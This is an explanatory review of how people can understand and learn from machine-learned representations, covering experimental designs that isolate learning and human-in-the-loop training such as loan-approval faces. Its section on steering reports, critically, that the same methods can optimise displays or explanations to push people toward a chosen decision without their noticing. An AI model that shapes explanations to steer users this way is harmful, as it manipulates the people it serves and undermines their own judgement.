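# Learning representations that people can understand and use, and testing whether their own judgement improves

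## What it means to use a model's representation, and how to test it

A machine-learning model turns its input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a chess position, into a list of numbers and computes its answer from that list. The list is the model's representation of the input. Engineers once designed representations by hand, but in representation learning the model learns them from data. Since the 2010s, a smaller group of researchers has studied whether people can use these representations too. A pattern that a model learned from thousands of medical scans or chess games might improve a doctor's or player's judgement, if someone can express it in a form that person can understand.

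One everyday task is judging from a photograph whether fat makes up more than 30% of the nutrients on a plate of food. A neural network for this task might encode each photograph as 200 numbers, or a point in a 200-dimensional space. Training adjusts the encoding until fatty and lean plates lie on opposite sides of a boundary in that space, but no single number has to stand for cheese or frying. Information about cheese may be spread across ninety of the numbers, each of which also varies with the lighting and the colour of the plate.

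Training for accuracy minimises a loss that does not depend on whether people can understand the representation. Let x be the photograph, φ(x) its representation, f the final step that turns the representation into an answer, and y the correct answer. Training adjusts φ and f to make the average of ℓ(y, f(φ(x))) small, where the loss ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a legible encoding has one number for cheese, one for oil and so on, and we rotate the whole 200-dimensional space by an arbitrary angle. Each new number would be a mixture of all the old ones. If f begins by multiplying the vector by a matrix, as the next layer of a neural network does, we can change that matrix to undo the rotation exactly, and the loss stays the same. Some network designs do favour particular axes for other reasons, but accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the legible encoding to any of its infinitely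 many rotated versions.

Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*. They projected three-dimensional point clouds onto a plane so that a machine classifier sorted the results without error, but the plots were unintelligible to people. Their notation helps identify what was missing. An embedding φ turns the input x into a vector, a visualisation ρ turns the vector into something to look at, and the person applies a judgement h to what they see, giving the decision h(ρ(φ(x))).

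A representation becomes human-facing when somebody supplies the ρ, such as a plot, a set of examples, a written rule or a named concept. For the plate of food, the display might show four other plates that the network encodes as similar, or list the ingredients it has recognised. "Human-facing" describes only the format, so a scatterplot of a scrambled encoding is human-facing even though it is useless. Testing whether a given display is useful requires an experiment with people.

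### Predicting the model, deciding with it, learning from it

A person who sees a model's representation of a plate of food may use it to predict the model's answer, to reach a better answer of their own, or to learn to judge food better without its help. People can gain one of these abilities without the others. Someone who notices that the system has mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce can predict its answer without having learned anything about fat. Similarly, someone who copies every recommendation from a system that is right 80% of the time will score 80% without having understood any of them.

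*Aided accuracy* is how often a person decides correctly while they can see the machine's output, and *unaided accuracy* is how often they do so without it. A *learning gain* is the rise in unaided accuracy on new items, minus the rise in a control group that only practised. *Transfer* is applying what a person has learned to problems of a different kind from those studied, and *retention* is how much of a learning gain remains after a delay.

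Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, makes the same distinction, using Y for the output a person produces with the tool and ΔK for the change in what they can do without it. Psychologists have long distinguished performance during practice from learning that lasts after a delay, and have found that each can occur without the other. The best-known recent example in Fan's review is a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later unaided exam. Students who used a version of the same model that gave hints instead of solutions scored 127% higher in practice and showed no statistically detectable deficit on the exam. Chatbots of this kind give people answers rather than showing them a representation,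 but the large recent experiments on unaided accuracy used chatbots, and their methods can also be used to test representations.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a conflict between immediate accuracy and learning. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which features of a case a person considers, when the person has mistaken beliefs about how much each feature matters. Showing features the person already understands gives better decisions at first, while showing more informative ones lowers accuracy until the person learns their importance and raises it afterwards. The more weight the algorithm's objective gives to future decisions, the more often it chooses the informative features. A designer who tunes a display for aided accuracy over a short session therefore favours immediate accuracy over learning, perhaps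 without noticing the trade-off.

### Levels of evaluation

For a long time the field had no agreed way to test any of this. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that claims of interpretability rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed a three-level scheme for testing them that researchers still use as a reference.

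Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the experimenter counts the errors. The natural baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can replace scarce experts. One such test is forward simulation, in which a participant sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant says what would have to change in the input for the output to change. In a forced choice, the participant picks the better of two explanations. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as how few features a model uses or how shallow its decision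 tree is, and optimises it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim meant functional measures for cases where human experiments had already validated the property in question, or where such experiments would be premature or unethical. In practice, human studies are rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers with keywords for explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 (0.7% of the total) included a human study of some form. A keyword search will have missed some studies and included papers that were not intended to make claims about people, so the exact share is unreliable. Even if it were several times higher, most of the literature would still rely on functional measures alone.

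Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme sorts experiments by how realistic the people and the task are, not by whether people can still see the machine's output when they answer. It puts diagnosis with a system's support, which measures accuracy with help, under the same heading as a homework-hint system judged by students' post-test scores, which measures accuracy without help. An application-grounded study, the most demanding kind in the scheme, can therefore fail to test whether people learn.

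### Does predicting the model stand in for deciding well?

Forward simulation is easy to run, and many researchers have used it on the assumption that people who can predict a model will also decide well with its help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption with the plates of food. Its simulated AI was right on 18 of 24 photographs and had two styles of explanation. The inductive style showed four other plates that the AI supposedly categorised as similar, and left the participant to draw the conclusion. The deductive style listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

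In the first experiment, 183 people did the proxy task. They saw a photograph of each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. Each person saw inductive explanations for half of the plates and deductive explanations for the rest. They were right 64% of the time with either style. But 62% would rather have worked with the inductive AI, and they rated their trust in it at 3.55 on a five-point scale, against 3.40 for the deductive one.

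In the second experiment, 102 other people made the actual decision about the same plates. Of these, 18 worked without AI, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, again half in each style. Accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. Unlike in the first experiment, most people (63%) preferred the deductive AI, and trust was 3.68 for deductive explanations and 3.44 for inductive ones. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% of the time with deductive ones.

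Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real one, and that trust and preference did not predict performance. They attribute this to effort, because the proxy task requires people to study the explanation, whereas people judging plates can skip it and accept the recommendation. A further study fits this account. When 11 people thought aloud while making the actual decisions, 8 preferred the inductive explanations, as in the proxy task, presumably because talking made them pay attention to the explanations.

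The differences in trust are small, though the team replicated both experiments and got the same main results. The evidence that explanations work better than bare recommendations, 74% against 68%, is weaker than the p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the statistical test treated about two thousand answers from 84 people as independent. The comparison for wrong recommendations is within each person and does not have this problem.

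The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people who had its recommendations and explanations did about as well as they would have by copying it. The group without AI scored 46% on a yes-or-no question, which is about chance, so participants brought almost no skill of their own to the task. We can't tell whether they gained any, because nobody in the main groups judged plates afterwards without the AI.

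More recent experiments have added a study phase. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants did forward simulation over 20 training trials with feedback after each prediction, then 20 test trials without feedback. Explanations were correct between 55% and 100% of the time, depending on the group. During training, only the group with fully correct explanations rose above chance, which took about seven trials. The group with 85% correct explanations was, on average, indistinguishable from guessing, so methods that are right most of the time may still not help people predict a model. In *CoAX* (2026), participants labelled cases both with and without explanations on the screen. Those who had studied with explanations based on the weight of each input feature did better than people who had never seen any, even after the explanations were removed. People can therefore retain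 some benefit from explanations, but measuring how much and for how long requires a more careful design.

### A design that isolates learning

In a sound experiment, the researcher assigns people at random to a treated group and a control group, and everybody takes a pre-test without help. Both groups then work through the same problems for the same time, with the same feedback on their answers, but only the treated group sees the human-facing representation. Afterwards everybody takes an unaided post-test on new items as hard as those in the pre-test, and another such test days or weeks later. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar comparison with self-study in its definition of a machine that teaches. Leaving out any part of this design allows a particular error, and nearly all of these errors appear in recent studies.

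Random assignment keeps the groups from differing in ability or motivation before they start. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, let people solve board-game puzzles with a chatbot and then similar puzzles alone. Those who reasoned aloud to the chatbot did better later (a correlation of +0.36), and those who asked it for the solution did worse (−0.22). These correlations don't show that thinking aloud causes learning, because nobody was assigned to think aloud and better players may simply have more to say about a position. Li and colleagues call the correlations observational for this reason.

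Random assignment does not keep groups comparable if people then leave them at different rates. This happened in the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). People solved twelve fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then three more without it. The AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve, and someone who cannot add fractions can easily pass that filter with GPT-5. The control group shrank from 163 to 120 people and the AI group only from 191 to 185, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a pre-test instead. Exclusion rates were nearly equal, at 12% and 13%, and the gap narrowed from 17 points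 to 6 (71% against 77%). The smaller gap is the more credible estimate, although the second experiment differed in other ways too, so the new filter may not explain the whole change.

A pre-test also shows whether there is room to learn. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments on AI support to find how much better an ideal user of the explanations could have done. In one, where participants judged whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, the explanations held almost no information that participants were not already using, so their failure to improve was to be expected. The paper suggests running a pilot in which people work without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

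The practice-only control group removes the largest source of error, which is that people improve at almost anything they do for an hour. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), participants put six objects in order from a set of clues. They worked alone first, then for 20 minutes during which some could pay a small price to have an object's position revealed, then alone again. Among the 75 people who used no AI, the rate of correctly placed objects rose from 2.03 to 3.86 a minute, an improvement of 90% from practice alone. The group with access to cheap AI help improved by 1.32 objects a minute and the group without AI by 1.95, so the learning gain from cheap help was 1.32 − 1.95, or −0.63 objects a minute. Without the control group, the improvement of 1.32 would have looked like successful training.

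The evidence for this last difference is weak (p below 0.10 on a one-sided test). The shortfall was only in speed, and the groups were equally accurate at the end, so an experiment that recorded only accuracy would have missed it. Wu and colleagues also tried to predict each person's final unaided performance from their performance in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not, which shows that aided scores can overstate a person's skill.

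The control group has to match the treated group in everything except the representation. People may do worse when a helpful panel disappears simply because the screen has changed, so Liu and colleagues also gave their control group a sidebar, containing solutions its members had already seen, and removed it at the same time. Study time must match too, because a treated group that studies for longer will learn more whatever is on the screen. Matching feedback is at least as important. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed experiments on joint human and AI decisions. It found that explanations were associated with better results than either party achieved alone when participants also learned the correct answers, and with worse results when they did not. The studies also differed in many other ways, and the paper calls for experiments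 that vary feedback directly. But if the finding is right, giving feedback only to the treated group would produce a learning gain unrelated to the representation.

Using new items in the post-test rules out memory for particular answers. The new items need to be as hard as the old ones, because a difference in difficulty can look like learning or forgetting. Li and colleagues chose puzzles that called for the same strategic idea as the practised ones but had a different best first move. When the difficulty of the items isn't known, researchers usually write two tests and give half of each group test A first and the other half test B first. Participants also need to take the post-test without help. Online participants can open a chatbot in another window, and if the control group does this, its higher scores can hide a real gain in the trained group.

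Li and colleagues call success on such new puzzles *near transfer*, and the use of a skill in a radically different domain *far transfer*. By the definitions above, their near transfer is unaided accuracy on new items, and only success on a different kind of problem counts as transfer, for instance going from faults in electrical circuits to blockages in water pipes. A person can do well on new items with a rule of thumb based on surface features of the task, so only a test on another kind of problem shows whether they learned anything more general.

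The delayed test excludes gains that last only as long as the session. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, come close to the full design. They had 211 undergraduates study one of three unfamiliar topics, such as carbon capture, for up to 35 minutes in a supervised room, write an essay on it, and take tests without any help. Rooms were randomly assigned to have access to AI or not. Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test (control average 56.3%) and 3.9 points higher about a week later (control average 50.0%). That means 54% of the gain remained in percentage points, but 75% remained in standard deviations (0.28 at first, 0.21 later) because scores on the second test were less spread out, so claims about retention need to state their scale. All the students also took the immediate test, and taking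 a test is a form of practice, so a stricter design would test part of each group only after the delay.

These students gained from using AI, whereas those in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment did worse. The tasks differed, and so did the way people used AI. In the fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. In the essay experiment, 61% of the AI users worked with the chatbot in ways that Contractor and Reyes class as augmentation, chiefly by having it explain concepts. People chose how to use AI in both experiments, so it is a good hypothesis, but only a hypothesis, that this choice explains the different results. Liu and colleagues also tested people only minutes after removing the AI, so their results don't show whether the loss would have lasted until the next day.

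### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A team builds a display that shows how a network encodes plates of food, then tests the display on people who judge whether plates are fatty or lean.

| Group | Pre-test, unaided | Study phase, display in view | Post-test, unaided, new plates | Rise in unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 55% | 80% | 62% | 7 points |
| Control (practice only) | 55% | no display | 60% | 5 points |

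The team could truthfully report that accuracy rose by 25 points, from 55% to 80%, while people could see the display. Removing the display lost 18 of those points, and the team could also truthfully report the 7-point improvement that remained. Practice alone would account for 5 of those 7 points, so the learning gain is 2 points.

Even the 2 points may be noise. Suppose each test has 12 plates. For a person who is right about half the time, the standard error of a score on 12 items is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12) = 0.144, or about 14 percentage points. Someone whose true accuracy is 50% will quite often score 8 out of 12 on one day and 5 on the next. An individual's change from pre-test to post-test is therefore very weak evidence of whether their accuracy has changed.

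Averaging over more people reduces the noise, but slowly. The learning gain combines four averages, a pre-test and a post-test in each group, and with n people per group its standard error is about √(1 / 12n). With 100 people per group, that is 2.9 points, which is larger than the 2-point gain. About 830 people per group are needed for a 2-point gain to equal two standard errors. These figures account only for chance in the answers, not for real differences in how much people learn. Analysts can recover some precision by using the pre-test as a predictor in a regression instead of subtracting it.

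Effects in real experiments are often not much larger. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises a study by Warren and colleagues in which people trained with different explanations of blood alcohol content and then predicted new cases. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the answer to change, were right 63.6% of the time. Accuracy was 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with control explanations, so the best method beat the control by 4.6 percentage points. Lengthening the test is usually the easiest way to detect effects of this size. With 48 plates instead of 12, the invented experiment would need about 210 people per group, down from 830.

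## Training a representation on people's decisions: scatterplots and faces

Researchers usually train a model for accuracy, build a display for it, and bring in people only to test the result. If the test goes badly, they learn that the display fails, but not how to change the model. Some researchers have therefore involved people in training. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) had people help choose among models that were already accurate. Hilgard and colleagues went further and used people's decisions to adjust the representation itself.

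### Choosing among accurate models

Lage and colleagues looked for the model M that maximises p(X|M) × p(M), where X is the data. The first factor is large when the model fits the data. The second is a prior, which usually favours models with a property a computer can count, such as few non-zero coefficients. They instead based the prior on how long people took to work out a model's prediction when shown the features of a case and a drawing of the model, such as a decision tree. The score for each case was a fixed maximum time minus the average time people took, and p(M) was proportional to the average score over a sample of cases.

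Every evaluation of p(M) needs a user study, so the method is designed to need few of them. It first trains a varied set of models and discards those below an accuracy threshold. People then test a few of the remaining models, and a Gaussian process (a statistical method that predicts unknown values from similar known ones) estimates the response times for the others, with an uncertainty for each. The next model to test is the one with the lowest predicted time minus uncertainty, which favours models that seem quick to follow or whose response times are still very uncertain.

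Counting some property of the model would take less work, but it is not obvious which property to count. Lage and colleagues compared four common measures, including the length of a decision tree's paths and its number of nodes, and found that the best model by one measure could rank far down by another. In their simulations, measuring the right property on a few cases worked better than measuring the wrong one exactly. Their experiments with machine-learning researchers showed trends favouring different measures on different datasets.

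People in this scheme can only choose among models the computer has already found. The score also rewards models whose outputs people can predict quickly, but Buçinca and colleagues showed with the plates of food that this need not accompany good decisions. Lage and colleagues chose this measure as a stand-in for cases without a defined task, and note that a measure of joint decision-making could replace it. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) later turned from selecting models to learning representations with people in the loop, in *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*.

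### A person in place of the last layer

Hilgard and colleagues removed the network's final step f and put a person there, so that the decision is h(ρ(φ(x))). The designer chooses the visualisation ρ in advance, for instance a scatterplot, and never changes it. Training adjusts only θ, the parameters of the embedding φ. Because ρ is fixed, we can treat it as part of h and write the objective over m training cases as

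min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, h(φ_θ(xᵢ))).

The only change from ordinary training is that h replaces f. A person looking at a plot can't undo a rotation of the representation the way a network's next layer can. With h in the formula, an illegible encoding leads to wrong decisions, which raise the loss.

Showing people a model's prediction is a special case in which the display contains one number. Hilgard and colleagues object that the number helps only if people follow it, and gives them little to combine with their own knowledge.

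Improving θ requires knowing how a small change in θ would change the loss. By the chain rule, this is the product of three effects: the effect of θ on the representation z = φ_θ(x), the effect of z on the person's decision, and the effect of the decision on the loss. A computer can calculate the first and third, but not the second, because there is no formula to differentiate for how a particular person's decision depends on the display. An experimenter could try to estimate the second effect by showing the person many slightly altered displays, but would have to repeat this after each of thousands of small training steps.

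The solution is a human proxy model, written ĥ ("h-hat"), which is a small neural network that predicts people's decisions from z. Training alternates between people and the proxy:

1. Compute z for a sample of training cases, show people the resulting displays, and record their decisions a.
2. Fit ĥ to predict a from z.
3. Hold ĥ fixed and adjust θ so that ĥ(φ_θ(x)) comes as close as possible to the true outcomes y.
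4. Return to step 1 with the new displays.

The target in step 2 is what people decided, including their mistakes, and the target in step 3 is the truth. If people tend to approve a loan when they see a smiling face, step 2 captures that tendency and step 3 assigns smiling faces to the loans that borrowers repaid.

The proxy only has to indicate which changes to displays like the current ones would improve decisions, so it doesn't have to be a good model of people in general. As θ changes, the displays become less like those that people have judged and ĥ becomes less reliable, which is why the loop repeatedly collects new decisions from people. Hilgard and colleagues point out that the loop can settle on a mediocre solution, and that people who behave differently from one round to the next can send it in the wrong direction.

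The method needs relatively few human decisions. In the loan study, people judged 400 training loans in the first round and 200 in each of the next four, while step 3 could use all of the nearly 76,000 loans in the training set.

### Scatterplots

The first experiment has a known right answer. Each case is a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions. The points form an X or an O when projected onto one plane, but most other projections hide the shape. φ is a matrix that a penalty keeps close to a rotation, and ρ plots two of the resulting coordinates. Training amounts to turning the cloud until a person can see the letter. The proxy is a tiny image-recognition network that receives the density of points on a 6×6 grid.

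Twelve computer science students took part, each with their own projection. They completed a training phase and then a testing phase. Each phase had up to five rounds of 15 plots, and φ changed between rounds. The students saw no predictions and never learned whether their answers were right. In the testing phase, average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round, where the projection was random, to 91% in the fifth (p < 0.01).

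Hilgard and colleagues argue that the students had not simply become better at reading noisy plots, because accuracy rose by only 3 points between the first round of training and the first round of testing. In between, the students had labelled up to 75 plots, with projections fitted to their own answers, before going back to a random projection. This comparison is the closest that any of the three experiments comes to testing unaided accuracy, and by this measure the students had learned almost nothing they could use without the fitted display.

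With 12 people and 15 plots, though, each round contains only 180 answers. Even if every answer were independent, the standard error of the difference between two rounds would be about 5 points, so a practice effect of 10 points would be compatible with the measured 3. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole rise of 23 points, but it could explain part of it. The study could have measured that part with a control group that judged as many plots from an unchanging random projection, or it could have shown the final projections to people who had never seen the earlier ones.

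The stopping rule may also have raised the final figure. The program ended the test as soon as a student labelled all 15 plots correctly, which nine of the twelve did. A student whose true accuracy stays at 90% has a 21% chance of a perfect round, and about a 60% chance of at least one in four rounds. If a perfect score also counted for the rounds a student then skipped, as seems likely, the final figure of 91% is somewhat too high. In that case, the other three students averaged about 64% at the end, no better than the group's starting level.

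Most of the successful projections showed a recognisable X and O, but a few suited only the person who had trained them. For example, a student who associated straight lines with X could end up with a projection that turned every X into something like a line. This would satisfy the objective, which depends only on whether h decides correctly, but another person might not be able to read the plot.

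Hilgard and colleagues reported a further experiment, on written reviews, in an early preprint but left it out of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. People judged whether a review was positive or negative from a handful of its words. They were right 65% of the time when the words were chosen by LIME, a standard method for explaining a model's predictions, and 76% of the time when they were chosen by the new method. A classifier given the full reviews scored 78%. One of LIME's most frequent signs of a negative review was the word "movie", which may help an engineer find a flaw in the classifier but doesn't help a reader judge the review. The training decisions in this experiment came from a dictionary of word sentiment, not from people, so even a crude proxy can be good enough if people use the display roughly as the proxy predicts.

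### Faces for loan applications

The second experiment used real loans from the lending platform Lending Club, about half of which had defaulted. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the most informative facts about an application alongside a face, then approved or denied the loan. The face represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant, and anyone who failed a quiz on this point could not continue.

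Statisticians have used faces to display data since 1973, when Herman Chernoff proposed drawing each data point as a simple face whose features, such as the curve of the mouth, stand for different variables. People read faces quickly and without effort, so they may notice patterns they would miss in a table. The designer of a Chernoff face chooses which variable controls which feature, but Hilgard and colleagues set this mapping through training. Their ρ morphed photographs of one actor along about ten dimensions, including happiness, trustworthiness, age and direction of gaze, and φ learned where on these dimensions to place each loan.

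Training only for correct decisions might reduce the faces to two, a happy one for "approve" and a sad one for "deny", which would amount to recommending a decision. To discourage this, the team added a second network to reconstruct the loan's data from z, and penalised φ when the reconstruction was poor.

People who saw only the loan data had an accuracy of 0.575, and those who also saw the faces reached 0.69 after six rounds of training. Accuracy was 0.70 for people who saw a machine's predicted probability of repayment instead of a face, and 0.73 for the machine alone. These figures come from the published version, which reports about 5,000 decisions (an earlier preprint gives about 6,000). The faces raised people's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, but did no better than showing the predicted probability. The final test used only 200 loans, so each score has a standard error of about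 3 points, and the difference between 0.69 and 0.70 is too small to be meaningful.

To test whether the faces conveyed more than a recommendation to approve or deny, the team randomly shuffled them among the loans that ĥ predicted people would approve, and separately among those it predicted they would deny. If the faces conveyed only a recommendation, shuffling would make no difference, but accuracy fell. The reported significance test (p < 0.03) shows only that accuracy differed between at least some of the groups, so it doesn't establish that shuffling reduced accuracy.

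Shuffling also destroys information about degree, since a face that means "almost certainly approve" can end up on a loan that should have had one meaning "approve, just barely". We would therefore expect a drop even if the faces carried only a single graded prediction. Hilgard and colleagues argue against that reading because no single facial dimension closely matches the predicted decision (R² never exceeds 0.7), but one number can be spread over several dimensions. Exchanging faces only among loans with nearly the same value of ĥ would be a stricter test.

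There is better evidence that the faces contain more than a verdict, whether or not people used the additional information. A linear model could recover a loan's interest rate from z quite well (R² of 0.79) and its length moderately well (0.57), but nothing about the borrower's debt-to-income ratio. Apparent trustworthiness helped encode every variable, while anger was barely used. With faces, 83% of people said they had relied on the loan data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% with the predicted probability.

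Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers know little about lending, have nothing at stake and tend to follow a machine's prediction, whereas professionals often overrule one. Paying bonuses made no meaningful difference to performance. The team therefore aimed to show that an abstract display can convey useful advice and still leave people to deliberate, not to beat predictive advice or turn crowdworkers into loan officers. The accuracy figures support the claim that the display conveys useful advice, but the evidence that people still deliberated comes mostly from participants' own reports.

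The framework assumes that h is fixed, so if people adapt to a display, h stands for their behaviour once they have finished adapting. In the loan study, each person judged 40 loans, and the team recruited new people for every round, partly to control for human learning. Nobody could carry practice from one round to the next, which makes the rise over the rounds easier to interpret than the one in the scatterplot study. But the study was not designed to measure whether people learned to judge loans. The team could have made a first estimate of this by removing the face for each person's last ten loans and comparing the results with those of people who had never seen a face.

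The assumption also affects what the loop optimises. In each round, ĥ describes people who are new to the display, so training favours faces that work for newcomers. A richer display that took people an hour to master would do badly in step 2, and step 3 would move away from it. Noti, Donahue and colleagues drop the assumption in their theoretical model, which is how the conflict between immediate and later accuracy arises there.

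### A less accurate model for a better-informed doctor

People sometimes know things that a model doesn't. In the third experiment, simulated emergency room doctors assess patients' risk with the help of a linear model. Each doctor is a formula that Hilgard and colleagues wrote.

The true risk is y = x_d + x_c + s, where x_d is 1 if the patient has diabetes, x_c is 1 if the patient has cardiovascular disease, and s, from 0 to 3, is how long the condition progressed before the patient came in. A patient is at high risk if y is above 3. The doctor knows s, but it is not an input to the model. The model is given the patient's race and income level, each coded as 0 or 1. Neither affects the risk directly, but both correlate with s, because in this invented population some groups reach the hospital later than others.

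A model trained for accuracy substitutes race and income for the missing s. In the simulated data, s is scattered around the sum of the race and income codes, so the best linear prediction is close to x_d + x_c + race + income. A model better suited to the doctor would give only x_d + x_c. Suppose two patients both have s = 2. Patient A has both diabetes and cardiovascular disease, and a 1 on one of the two social variables. Patient B has only diabetes, but a 1 on both social variables.

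| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 4 (high) | 3 (not high) |
| Four-feature model alone | 3 (not high) | 3 (not high) |
| Four-feature model, doctor adds s | 5 (high) | 5 (high) |
| Two-feature model alone | 2 (not high) | 1 (not high) |
| Two-feature model, doctor adds s | 4 (high) | 3 (not high) |

The four-feature model misses patient A. If the doctor adds s to its output, the delay counts twice and the doctor wrongly flags patient B. On its own, the two-feature model never flags anyone, because its output never exceeds 2. But a doctor who adds s to its output is right every time.

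Training has to find the second model without observing s, which is possible because the true outcomes are available. The proxy includes an estimate of what the doctor will add, computed as a weighted sum of y and the patient's features. In this example such a sum can equal s exactly, because s = y − x_d − x_c. Once ĥ contains that estimate, step 3 can find the model the doctor would use best.

The experiment compared four kinds of simulated doctor, each working with the ordinary model and with a model trained around that doctor's behaviour. The ordinary model scored 0.890 by itself.

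| Simulated doctor | With the ordinary model | With the model trained for this doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds s | 0.674 | 1.0 |
| Adds s less often the more weight the model puts on race or income | 0.894 | 1.0 |
| The same, but knows s only roughly | 0.891 | 0.951 |
| Never adds s | 0.891 | 0.891 |

The doctor who always adds s does far worse with the accurate model than the model does alone. The second doctor avoids counting the delay twice, but only by nearly always leaving s out. Both doctors are perfect when the model omits the delay and they account for it themselves.

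The logic applies wherever a model's inputs overlap with what its user already knows, but the perfect scores depend on a favourable setup. The outcome has no noise, so s can be worked out exactly from y. The team also gave the proxy the same structure as the simulated doctors, including a switch that responds to the model's weights. Real doctors do not follow a formula the designer knows in advance, and real outcomes depend on many things besides what the doctor noticed.

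### The worry about steering

The target in step 3 does not have to be the truth for the training loop to work. If we replace y with "approve" for every loan, the same procedure will search for faces that get loans approved. A designer who earns a fee on each loan would have a reason to do that, and people shown a trustworthy-looking face cannot check what it encodes.

In the first round of the loan study, when the faces were still arbitrary, people who saw them did worse than people who saw only the data, so they were responding to expressions that meant nothing. Later, accuracy also rose among people who said they had relied mainly on the data, though this trend was not statistically significant. Hilgard and colleagues suggest that these people may have misreported how they decided, or may not have noticed the faces' influence, or that only those good at using the data still relied on it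 once the advice had improved. If either of the first two explanations is right, asking people how they decided would be a poor safeguard.

Hilgard and colleagues reply that both researchers and practitioners must scrutinise systems built to promote particular decisions. They say that such systems should be used transparently, that the system's goals should align with the user's, and that people should know what they reveal about how they think. They also recommend following existing ethical guidelines for persuasive technology. In an early preprint, they conceded that methods of influence learned in one area might carry over to others, but added that news rankings and targeted advertising raise the same problem. All of this is reasonable, but it depends on whoever runs the system, because nothing in the method checks whose goals it serves.

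Others have since built systems to steer people towards a chosen decision. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2024. One predicts how a user will respond and selects the combination of explanations most likely to make the user's decision match the AI's recommendation. The other changes the importance scores an explanation gives to features, to move people towards a target decision. Shu and colleagues criticise both systems for prompting a response without making the underlying facts clearer, and report that the systems' results were mixed.

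### Successors that use text

Shu and colleagues apply the idea of a human proxy to written explanations. Their task is to tell whether a short text comes from a person or an AI. Volunteers saw Reddit posts, or versions rewritten by GPT-5.4, along with AI-written hints that described features to look for but deliberately included no verdict. Over four months, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions and were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

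The team then trained a simulator, their version of ĥ, to predict these decisions from a language model's internal representation of the text and the hint together. They used the simulator to train Qwen 3.6, an openly available language model, to write better hints. For each text, Qwen writes eight candidate hints, and the simulator estimates the probability q that a person who reads each one will answer correctly. The reward is 1 + log q, with a floor of −5. It is about 0.9 when q = 0.9, 0.3 when q = 0.5, and −1.3 when q = 0.1, so the penalty for a misleading hint is larger than the reward for an excellent one. In a randomised experiment, people given the trained model's hints had an estimated accuracy of 63.7%. This was 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with the alternatives, which included training the model for its own accuracy and training it to write the kind of hint that Qwen 3.6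 itself preferred when comparing two.

The simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on texts it had not seen. The team compares this with a maximum of 72.9%, the score for always naming the majority answer to each pair of text and hint. But each pair had only about four decisions, and when four people each toss a coin, the more common side accounts for 69% of the tosses on average. The true limit for predicting new decisions is therefore probably well below 72.9%, and 71.0% is hard to interpret. The better evidence for the simulator is that hints trained on it helped real people.

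Unlike the face study, this method collects human decisions only once and then freezes the simulator, so training could drift towards hints unlike any that people have judged. A penalty for departing from the original language model limits this drift, but does not correct the simulator as a new round of human decisions would. The gain in accuracy also does not show whether a hint helps by pointing to a real feature of the text or by using wording that makes people suspect that an AI wrote the text. The second would again be a disguised recommendation.

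In *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) also aim to help people without deciding for them. Their system writes guidance that a doctor uses to make a diagnosis. Earlier guidance of this kind covered every possible outcome and was hard to digest, so they use a statistical procedure that selects fewer outcomes and limits how often it omits true ones. This limit applies to the machine's selection, whereas Hilgard's and Shu's teams optimise a prediction of what the person will decide.

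Shu's volunteers learned the right answer after every text and judged about nine texts on average, so some may have improved along the way. The simulator receives only the text and the hint, not how many texts the person has already seen, so it would treat any such improvement as noise.

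## Matching a model's sense of similarity to a person's

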